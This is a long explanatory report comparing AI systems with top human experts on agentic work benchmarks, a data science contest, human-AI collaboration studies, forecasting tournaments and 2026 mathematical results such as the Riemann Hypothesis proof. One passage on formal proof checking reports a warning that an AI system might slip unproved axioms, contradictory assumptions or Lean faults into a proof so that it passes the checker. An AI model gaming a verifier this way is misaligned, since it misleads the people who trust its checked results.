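Newer models' scores depend heavily on the test. On APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and corporate law, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5 per cent, compared with a best score of 30 per cent in February 2026, though the benchmark has since moved to a new version. On GDPx, a hard benchmark from SemiAnalysis, Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that nearly every model scored zero in both finance and law. One GDPx task is set during an $880 million takeover of a snack company and requires the model to search about 2,000 files for the facts. Together, the results show how quickly AI performance falls as the assignment gets larger, but neither includes a human score, so they don't show whether a top banker would do better.

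### Data science

AgentDS is a rare case in which AI systems faced people who were competing to win. *AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 challenges in commerce, food production, healthcare, insurance, manufacturing and retail banking. Entrants get data about past cases and predict outcomes for new ones, such as which insurance claims are fraudulent or which patients will return to hospital. The organisers score the predictions against hidden outcomes, so presentation does not affect the score.

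In October 2025, 29 teams totalling 80 people entered the contest, which was open to anyone. The teams had ten days and up to 100 submissions per challenge, and they could use any AI tools. Afterwards, Luo's team ran AI systems on the same challenges without human help. Five models each wrote one program per challenge from a description and a preview of the data. Three agents, all using Claude Opus 4.7, could run their code and improve it for up to ten minutes per challenge.

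The organisers scored each entry by its rank in the challenge. With n entries, the one in place r gets

q = (n + 1 − r) / n.

First place therefore earns 1, last place earns 1/n, and a team that skips the challenge earns 0. The overall score averages these results within each industry, then across the six industries.

| Entrant | How it worked | Overall score | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best team | People with AI tools | 0.860 | 1 |
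| MorphMind | Agent, ten minutes per challenge | 0.510 | 9 |
| Claude Code | Agent, ten minutes per challenge | 0.458 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | One program per challenge | 0.415 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One program per challenge | 0.391 | 11 |
| Julius AI | Agent, ten minutes per challenge | 0.382 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | One program per challenge | 0.325 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One program per challenge | 0.216 | 14 |
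| GPT-4o | One program per challenge | 0.183 | 14 |
| Median team | People with AI tools | 0.156 | 15 |

Several AI systems share a place because Luo's team ranked each one as if it alone had joined the teams.

No AI system matched the top teams in any industry. AI sometimes came close to winning individual challenges. GPT-5.5, for instance, scored 0.933 at predicting the shelf life of food, but close to zero on several other challenges.

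Luo and colleagues designed the data to expose over-reliance on the main table. They moved information that affected the outcome into images, documents or other files, and checked that standard methods did poorly without it. In an earlier dataset of this kind, pictures of roofs held facts that mattered for insuring the buildings. The AI systems tended to load the main table, apply a familiar method and make little use of the other files. The better teams added knowledge that wasn't in the data. In the healthcare challenges, for example, they compared patients' vital signs with the normal medical ranges. Some also rejected the model with the best score on their practice data because they suspected it had learned quirks of those data.

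MorphMind's ninth place looks better than it was because many teams skipped challenges. A team that won every challenge in three industries and skipped the other three would score 0.5 and finish below MorphMind. But the agents had at most 170 minutes for all 17 challenges, while the teams had ten days. With more time, the agents might have opened the images and documents they neglected. The ranking also doesn't measure how much more accurate the best teams' predictions were, since a tiny improvement can move a team up several places.

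The result may already be out of date for AI working alone. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are no longer the strongest models, and the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 shows how much newer models can improve on the same tasks. But the teams used the AI tools of October 2025 and still beat models released months later. They would probably also do better with current tools.

Luo and colleagues conclude that people and AI together outperform either alone. The competition supports the comparison with AI alone but not the one with people alone, because no group of teams had to work without AI. It also can't separate the value of human judgement from that of nine extra days.

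### Does a person working with AI still beat AI alone?

A person who reviews an AI system's answers can correct its mistakes, but can also replace right answers with wrong ones. Suppose the AI is right with probability p, the reviewer corrects a share c of its wrong answers, and spoils a share f of its right ones. The share of right answers after the review is

p + (1 − p)c − pf.

Having a person review an AI's answers improves accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more wrong answers than they spoil right ones. Suppose a reviewer corrects 60 per cent of the AI's mistakes and changes 10 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, the review raises accuracy to 84 per cent. If the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, the same review lowers it to 88.5 per cent. To improve on the more accurate AI, this reviewer would have to spoil fewer than about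 3 per cent of its right answers. The best people in a field presumably correct more mistakes and spoil fewer right answers than others do, but their advantage has to grow as AI improves if their reviews are to keep helping.

Experiments confirm that adding a person doesn't always help. Margondai and colleagues discuss a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments on people working with AI, and conclude that simply combining the two often produces worse results than the better one working alone. Most of the experiments predate current language models and used simple systems that sorted cases into categories. The results also varied widely, with a heterogeneity of 97.7 per cent, meaning that nearly all the variation came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. The average is therefore a poor guide to how well an expert would do with a 2026 model,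 though people may well still tend to accept wrong advice and reject good advice.

#### The consultant experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, published in *Organization Science* in 2026, reports how 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group, a leading management consultancy, performed in an experiment. They worked without AI, with the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023, or with that model and some training in how to use it.

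About half of the consultants developed a new shoe, from first ideas to a marketing plan. The others had to identify which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed this second task to mislead GPT-4. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything that mattered, but details in the interview notes changed the answer.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
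| New shoe: average quality, out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| New shoe: time to reach the last question | 84 minutes | 61 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Choice of brand: correct | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Choice of brand: coherence, out of 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Choice of brand: time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

AI made the consultants faster at both tasks but improved their work on only one. On the brand task, training made them quicker and more persuasive, but the trained group was the least accurate of the three. Graders who didn't know the right answer gave wrong recommendations written with AI about 7 out of 10 for coherence, and right ones written without it about 6.

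The experiment doesn't show whether a consultant with AI beats AI alone, because the main comparison didn't include answers from GPT-4 by itself. The brand result is also weak evidence of what current models can do. The designers tested and adjusted the task until GPT-4 struggled with it, and a frontier model that reads spreadsheets and interview notes together might not make the same mistake. The effect of a polished wrong answer on its reader probably still applies to newer models, since they write at least as persuasively and their remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

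#### Where AI alone did best, and where people added something

An advertising study did include AI working alone, and it measured customers' behaviour instead of graders' opinions. According to Kahn, professors at New York University and Emory University compared beauty advertisements made by human experts, made by experts and then edited by AI, and made entirely by AI. The ones made entirely by AI did best, raising the share of people who clicked by 19 per cent in an online trial. AI editing made the experts' advertisements less effective. But when people learned that AI had made an advertisement, they were almost a third less likely to buy.

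The image generators in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are unlikely to do worse. But the study tested only one kind of collaboration, in which AI changed a finished human design. Kahn points out that it might have worked better to have experts choose among AI designs or improve them, which the study didn't test.

Kahn also describes a study in which doctors who gave a second opinion after seeing ChatGPT's diagnosis did better than either doctors or ChatGPT alone. When ChatGPT gave the second opinion on a doctor's diagnosis, the results were worse than ChatGPT's own. This fits the reviewing formula if the doctors were better than ChatGPT at telling which of the other's answers to change. The study used an older version of ChatGPT, and a doctor's review would help less if a newer model made fewer mistakes that doctors could catch.

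*AppSci-Bench* (2026) compared people with an AI agent at building AI agents for business tasks in areas such as banking and compliance. Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours, and they could use the same model as the agent, Claude Opus 4.8. Both sides could question a simulated business user about what was needed. The agent scored below the better of the two people on most tasks, and on three tasks it did no better than either of them, but neither side was consistently ahead.

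Comparing the better of two people with the agent's average puts the agent at a disadvantage. If the people and the agent were equally good and their results varied equally, the better of two human attempts would still beat the average of three AI attempts about 71 per cent of the time. But *AppSci-Bench* averaged only the agent's successful attempts, which favours the agent. The scores are therefore compatible with a person adding little or nothing to Claude Opus 4.8 on these tasks, even after up to four hours of work. Each task had only two people, none of them chosen as a leader in the field, so the scores can't show how much one of the best engineers would have added.

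## Do AI systems forecast events better than the best human forecasters?

Much analysis ends in a prediction, such as whether a company will miss its targets or a bill will pass. On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems now predict about as accurately as the best human forecasters. In September 2026 an AI system won a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants. There is much less evidence on how they compare when questions take years to resolve, or when predicting the effects of a particular decision.

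### Superforecasters and the Brier score

Forecasting avoids two problems with the tests discussed earlier, because forecasts can be checked against what happens and the answer to a question about the future can't be in a model's training data. Forecasting tournaments have also identified top performers, called superforecasters, who have repeatedly predicted events more accurately than other participants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell what would happen from what wouldn't as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

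The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. A forecaster gives an event a probability p, and the outcome o is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the average of (p − o)² over all the questions, so lower is better. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

| Question | Outcome | Ana's forecast | Ana's squared error | Ben's forecast | Ben's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
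| Will the bill pass? | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 100% | 0 |
| Will the strike go ahead? | No | 30% | 0.09 | 0% | 0 |
| Will the price of oil rise? | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 10% | 0.81 |
| Brier score | | | 0.097 | | 0.27 |

Ben was exactly right twice, but one confident mistake left him with a worse score than constant guessing. Exaggerating doesn't pay on average either. If an event's true probability is q, a forecast of p has an expected score of

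(p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p equals q. The second term is the part that no forecaster can avoid. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and close to zero for a near-certain event, so Brier scores from different sets of questions aren't directly comparable.

### How an AI forecasting system works

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie et al., 2025) describes a system from the hedge fund Bridgewater in which several AI agents research the same question independently. Each agent searches the news, uses the results to decide what to look up next, and finally gives a probability. Their forecasts can differ a lot because one agent may miss a key article or start from the wrong historical rate.

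Averaging the runs works well. When the team asked a language model to read all the forecasts and choose a final figure, it did worse than the average because it gave too much weight to outliers. The team therefore limited a supervisor agent to finding the points on which the agents disagree, running further searches to settle them, and then producing a combined forecast.

The last step corrects excessive caution. Language models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50 per cent, so a model might forecast 60 per cent when the evidence supports 85. The team corrects this with Platt scaling, which adjusts the odds, p/(1 − p). If the adjustment squares the odds, a forecast of 60 per cent becomes 69 and one of 90 becomes 99.

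| Questions | Superforecasters | AIA Forecaster | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 498 from ForecastBench, 2024 | 0.1110 | 0.1076 | – |
| 602 from ForecastBench, updated August 2025 | 0.1152 | 0.1099 | – |
| 76 of the 2024 questions, from prediction markets | 0.0740 | 0.0753 | 0.0965 |
| 1,610 from a busy prediction market, 2025 | – | 0.1258 | 0.1106 |

The differences between the AI system and the superforecasters are small enough to be due to chance. On the harder set in the last row, the AI was less accurate than the market price, which reflects the views of everyone who bets. Combining the AI's forecast with the price was more accurate than using the price alone, so the AI's forecast contained information missing from the price.

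All these results come from backtests, in which a system forecasts events that have already happened. The designers have to hide later news from it, which is difficult. Even with a date filter, a search for "Google stock price analysis" can return an article that reveals whether the share price reached the level in the question. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65 per cent of their search results leaked such information, but in a sample of 502 that they checked by hand, their automatic detector missed 9 of the 25 leaks.

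*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review from the forecasting platform Metaculus, casts doubt on reports that claim parity based on backtests, though it rates Bridgewater's as the most careful of them. Bridgewater's team also ran a live test in August 2025, but it included only 64 markets, too few to show whether the AI or the market forecast better.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench avoids leaks by asking only about events that haven't happened yet. Half its questions come from prediction platforms. The other half are "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as share prices and economic statistics.

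| Date | Measure | Superforecasters | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 questions | Brier score | 0.111 | 0.133 |
| October 2025 | Brier score, adjusted for difficulty | 0.081 | 0.101 |
| April 2026 | Brier Index, market questions only | 80.3 | 75.8 |
| August 2026 | Brier Index, market questions only | 75.6 | 76.6 |

The Brier Index is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the adjusted Brier score. Higher is better, and always forecasting 50% earns 50. The 2026 figures come from Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analysis in *The Copier Line* with published code. The superforecasters' index fell by almost five points although they made no new forecasts, because the benchmark rescales everyone's results as its pool of questions changes. On April's scale, the leading AI system's August score would be about 81.5, so the top AI score rose by nearly six points in four months rather than the one point shown in the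 table.

That leading system, from a company called Cassi, combines forecasts from several models. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that entries from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were each statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in overall accuracy. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

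The human baseline is a single set of forecasts that 39 superforecasters made in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved. AI systems have since answered thousands of different questions, so the comparison depends on how scores are adjusted for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams, which are more accurate. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* points out a bias in the other direction. The human score is the median of a group, which is usually more accurate than one of its members, so an AI system that equals it probably beats most individual superforecasters working alone.

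### How much the AI systems owe to market prices

For each market question, ForecastBench supplies the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. A system can do fairly well by repeating that price. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

Dominus calculated that submitting the market price unchanged would score 70.9 on the Brier Index. The benchmark's own simple AI forecasters score 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than giving the same probability every time. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for multiple tests. Cassi and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, came closest.

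Cassi scored almost six points more than it would have by copying the market price, so its result is hard to dismiss as copying. But the result doesn't show how well Cassi would do on questions without a market, which are the kind a company or ministry normally faces. The AIA Forecaster's scores on the 76 market questions give some idea. It scored 0.075 with the market price and 0.085 without it (lower is better), so without the price it still beat the market's 0.0965 but no longer equalled the superforecasters.

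### Metaculus' professionals against bots

Metaculus runs live contests in which bots can't see the human forecasts. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the human team consists of ten Pro Forecasters, whom the platform selects for their records and for explaining their reasoning clearly. The AI team consists of the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. Each team's forecast is usually the median of its members'. For a yes-or-no question, the AI team's score is

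100 × ln(b / h),

where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what actually happened. Zero means that they were equally accurate.

| Season | AI team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
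| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the true outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the Pros did, for example 49 per cent where the Pros gave 60. A score of −1.25 means about 1 per cent less. The bots improved much faster than Metaculus (2026) had expected in February, when it projected that AI would pass the Pros in mid-2027.

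The Pros may still have had a small lead. Metaculus reports that they did better on 64 per cent of the 99 questions. If the teams were equally likely to win each question, the Pros would do that well only about once in 200 times. The averages were close because the bots often won by larger margins. Nine of the ten Pros also beat every individual bot.

These contests also give some evidence on whether a person working with AI still forecasts better than AI alone. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other, and *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that Pros use language models too. Even so, they finished barely ahead of the bots, most of which ran on models that newer ones have since surpassed.

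### The first AI win of a Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, an AI system became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament open to people and bots. According to Hindustan Times, AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang of Texas, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat four startups that together had raised more than $15 million.

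The number of entrants makes the win look harder than it was. Of the 1,130 people who took part in the spring 2026 Cup, only 54 forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions. Forecasts earn more points the closer they are to the truth and the longer they stay close, so most of the other entrants had little chance. Hindustan Times adds that the entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, calls such results "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

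Luck could also have decided the order at the top. In Metaculus' spring contest for bots, even 297 questions weren't enough to separate the first bot from the tenth. Three AI systems in the top five are better evidence than one winner, but they may rely on the same underlying models and so have been lucky on the same questions. Liang's bot was also leading a separate contest for AI systems, which makes it more likely that the bot is unusually good.

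Betting results have the same problem. One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, which nobody can do by copying the market's prices. But it was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and the best returns among many traders are due partly to skill and partly to luck.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* argues that forecasters often use judgement because a full analysis would take too long, and that AI doesn't need this shortcut. Its author, who a year earlier thought AI couldn't compete with the best people, says it can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's agents read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. If this is right, AI can equal superforecasters without having better judgement.

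### Predicting scientific advances

The most negative recent result is in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which turned 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into questions. GPT-5.4 correctly picked the method behind an advance from four options 79 per cent of the time. When asked whether a described advance would happen by a given date, it was right only 49 per cent of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57 per cent of the time.

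One question was whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain type of drug strengthens opioid pain relief in mice without worse effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered no because such a specific finding seemed unlikely, but researchers did show it.

These scores are weak evidence of poor foresight. GPT-5.4 was right only about half the time even on advances that researchers had published before its training data ended. Many of the questions describe altered versions of real findings, so a model can fail because it can't tell a real result from a similar false one. The models also named dates that were too late, by 9.5 months on average for GPT-5.4. This is partly because Wu's team asked for dates only for advances that had happened by March 2026, so a forecaster who sensibly allowed for long delays would look too pessimistic. Even so, Astral Codex Ten's *The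 AI Forecasting Agenda* notes a similar tendency in forecasts of AI progress.

Wu's team tested single models rather than systems like Cassi's. They compared GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with people, so the result provides little evidence about current AI.

### Longer horizons and the effects of decisions

The Metaculus Cup covers about four months. ForecastBench includes longer questions, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that those with known answers are mostly the ones with the shortest horizons. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI over several years, though AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

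AI systems will readily answer questions whose outcomes won't be known for years. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a forecasting system from the startup FutureSearch took five minutes to estimate a 7 per cent chance of halving American respiratory infections by 2040. Its explanation was detailed and plausible, but nobody can score the forecast for another 14 years.

Decision-makers also need conditional forecasts, such as how a cut in police funding would affect crime. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute think the systems have improved but are still behind top superforecasters. These forecasts are hard to check because only one of the possible decisions gets made. The institute is therefore using Freeciv,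 a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens.

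## Have AI systems passed the best mathematicians at solving research problems?

Mathematics comes closer than any other kind of knowledge work to having the clear score of a Go match. A proof is either correct or not, and computers can increasingly tell which. Nobody has to wait years to score one, as they do with a long-range forecast. Mathematics also has many open problems that the best people in the field have tried and failed to solve, so a system that solves one has done something they could not.

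At the end of 2025, AI systems could win mathematics contests but had not solved an important open problem. During 2026 they solved several that leading mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, although specialists have yet to review some of the biggest claims.

| 2026 | Problem | Result | Standing at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Planar unit distance conjecture | Counterexample from an OpenAI model | Accepted; people have reused the method |
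| July | Jacobian conjecture | Counterexample from Anthropic's Claude Fable | Widely treated as settled |
| September | Navier–Stokes problem, with an external force | Proof from OpenAI's agents | Appears correct, not fully reviewed |
| October | 372 problems in many fields | 722 manuscripts from an OpenAI model | Mixed; three withdrawn within days |
| November | Riemann Hypothesis | Proof by a mathematician working with Claude | Computer-checked and certified by Lean experts; no decision on the prize |
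| November | VP ≠ VNP | Separate proofs from Anthropic and OpenAI | Computer-checked; no documented review by specialists |

### From contest problems to open ones

In July 2025 an OpenAI model scored 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. Olympiad problems are hard, but unlike open research problems, they are known to be solvable by a talented pupil in a few hours.

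The first claims that AI had solved open problems were disappointing. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) describes two from November 2025. OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had searched the web and reproduced existing solutions that nobody had noticed. Ten days later, the company Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had proved Erdős problem 124 in six hours. The proof passed a computer check, but Erdős had left out an important condition in two of the three papers where he stated the problem, and without it the result follows from a known theorem. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős' problems, compared the difficulty to that of a contest problem.

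Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, also put the models at about contest level in January 2026, according to Alberto (2026), who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. This was out of date by May, after an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Erdős during a routine evaluation. The problem is to place n points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. In a suitably scaled square grid, the number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than n, and Erdős thought no arrangement could do much better. The model found a family of arrangements that beats the grid by a factor of n^δ, where δ is a fixed positive number, so the advantage grows with n.

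The model did this without mathematical help from people. A week later, human researchers adapted its method to disprove another major conjecture, as The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports. This is good evidence that the proof contained a useful idea as well as a correct answer.

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a publicly available model, returned a proof of the 50-year-old Cycle Double Cover Conjecture. It took one hour, though it had been instructed to work for at least eight. OpenAI then published ten results from Astra, its unreleased model. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that Astra had also failed on other major problems, and The Decoder noted that AI had solved nothing in the two hardest categories of *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, Epoch AI's set of unsolved research questions. In September, OpenAI claimed to have solved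 one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The Decoder had earlier judged these problems to be as far out of reach for AI as for people.

### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture, which was 87 years old, is about functions that use polynomials to move points around. One such function sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). Another polynomial function undoes it by sending (u, v) to (u − v², v). But the function that sends (x, y) to (x², y) can't be undone, because it sends both (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (1, 0).

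The Jacobian determinant, J, measures how much a function stretches or shrinks a tiny area around each point. If the function sends (x, y) to (f, g), then

J = (∂f/∂x)(∂g/∂y) − (∂f/∂y)(∂g/∂x).

For the first function, J is 1 everywhere. For the second, J is 2x, which varies from point to point and is zero along the line where the function folds the plane. If J is never zero, points that start very close together always land in different places. The conjecture claims that if J is the same non-zero number everywhere, the function must have a polynomial inverse, so even distant points never land in the same place. It covers any number of dimensions and allows complex numbers.

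To disprove it, someone has to find polynomials with a constant J that send two different points to the same place. Algebra software can check both facts quickly, and the person checking needn't understand where the polynomials came from. Finding them is difficult because there are an enormous number of candidates.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 July that Claude Fable had found such an example. According to Alberto, the model worked alone. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the top prizes in mathematics, thought it "highly unlikely" that the model had found the example by brute force. The example was easy to check but much harder to learn from, and Tao then worked through it at length with GPT-5.6 to make sense of it.

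### Navier–Stokes and the October release

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Millennium problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a 166-page proof that it can. In the post quoted earlier, Aaronson notes that the proof requires a smooth external force to act on the fluid, and that the case without one remained open. He puts the computing cost of the proof at $15 million or more. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote the whole result in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

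People contributed a good deal to this result. Both OpenAI and its rivals built on an approach by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), OpenAI started on the problem after hearing that others were close to solving it, and used 10,000 agents. The others were Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who were using both Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster said OpenAI had followed the same route they had. Some critics claim that the company used unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its tools, which OpenAI strongly denies.

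In late November, mathematicians thought OpenAI's proof looked correct but hadn't fully checked it, according to Headtopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. By then, Alpöge and Buckmaster had announced a stronger solution. The episode shows that AI could finish a very hard proof at great expense, but it is weak evidence that AI could have found the approach on its own.

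The October release is better evidence of what a model can do with little help. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that one internal model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, and used about three hours of computing for each solution it found. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

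OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27 per cent. That would be about 234 full solutions, or 6 per cent of the problems the model tried. This success rate would be low in a contest, but it is very high for problems that nobody had solved. The 372 problems cover most broad areas of mathematics, more than any single mathematician works in.

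Leech and colleagues put the share of manuscripts with a complete Lean proof at 42 per cent. As of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, none with a Lean version, and repaired 14 others. Repairs are common in research mathematics, so these numbers aren't alarming, but they are a reason not to count every manuscript as a proven theorem.

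### What a formal proof check guarantees

Specialists normally check a proof by reading it and judging whether each step follows, which can take years if the argument is long. A formal proof breaks the argument into steps so small that a program can check them. Many mathematicians write formal proofs in Lean with the help of Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. Lean's kernel, a small core program, accepts a theorem only if every step follows from the axioms or from something it has already accepted. If the kernel has no faults, the theorem as written in the file is true, no matter how strange the proof is or who wrote it.

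The theorem that a computer has checked may still not be the one people care about. For Erdős problem 124, the check was sound but the statement lacked a condition. In a newer case, OpenAI claimed in November that multiplying two n × n matrices takes on the order of n^2.25 operations and that no method can do better. The paper's lower bound covers methods that use division, but *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) explains that the Lean proof covers only methods without it. Specialists still have to check the rest.

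Rute (2025), in a forum for Lean users, warned of other ways to mislead. An author can add an unproved claim as an axiom and derive the result from it. An AI system might exploit a fault in Lean itself, or introduce assumptions that contradict each other. For example, if a file assumes that a number is both less than 3 and greater than 5, Lean will accept any conclusion about it, because no such number exists. Rute added that such tricks had been rare.

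Until recently, writing formal proofs was so slow that few people did it for new research. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in September Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of code. By 9 November they could do it in 30 hours. Experts accepted Anthropic's formalisation, whereas a similar effort by Meta in May had been full of errors. AI systems can therefore now check much of their own mathematical reasoning before anyone reads it, but they can't do this for a legal memo or an investment report.

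### The Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function is a function of complex numbers, and the points where it equals zero hold information about how prime numbers are distributed. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from the negative even integers, all these points have real part 1/2. His conjecture became the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

One of OpenAI's October manuscripts claimed a large step towards proving the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had long been able to rule out zeros of the zeta function in a region beside the line where the real part is 1, but that region narrows higher up. The manuscript claimed to rule out zeros in a strip of constant width. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician quoted by thezvi, wrote that a human who had done this would have earned "an instant Fields Medal".

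On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compiled all 175,187 files and found that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Two comparison tools confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis, which rules out the mismatch that spoiled Aristotle's result.

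The Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof the next day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities used several separately written checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept a wrong argument. The proof could be false only if all these checkers shared an unnoticed fault or failed at the same time, which is far less likely than an error in a long proof that only people have read.

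The work began on 6 October and reached the full result in about six weeks. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to a similar situation for the real problem. Claude then took over much of the mathematics, including proposing how long a chain of theta lifts, a tool from number theory, the argument would need. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he admits to limited mastery of some of the mathematics. An expert working with AI therefore produced the proof, which doesn't establish that Claude could have solved the problem without someone who knew where to start.

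A person may also have been close to a proof. On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a draft proof of more than 900 pages that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. However, Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that the draft still has substantive gaps.

The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) reports that in December the institute hadn't decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize, because it wrote the rules before AI could do such work. The delay is due more to these rules than to doubts about the proof. Others have meanwhile cut the Lean code to 300,000 lines, and to 76,000 in an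 extremely compressed form, which will make it easier to study.

### VP ≠ VNP

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI separately published proofs of a 1979 conjecture by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains the conjecture with two calculations on a grid of numbers. For a 2 × 2 grid, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Written out in full, both have more than six billion terms for a 13 × 13 grid. Mathematicians know how to compute the determinant in a number of steps that grows only like a fixed power of the grid's size, and Valiant conjectured that no such method exists for the permanent. The determinant belongs to a class of calculations called VP, and the permanent belongs to one called VNP.

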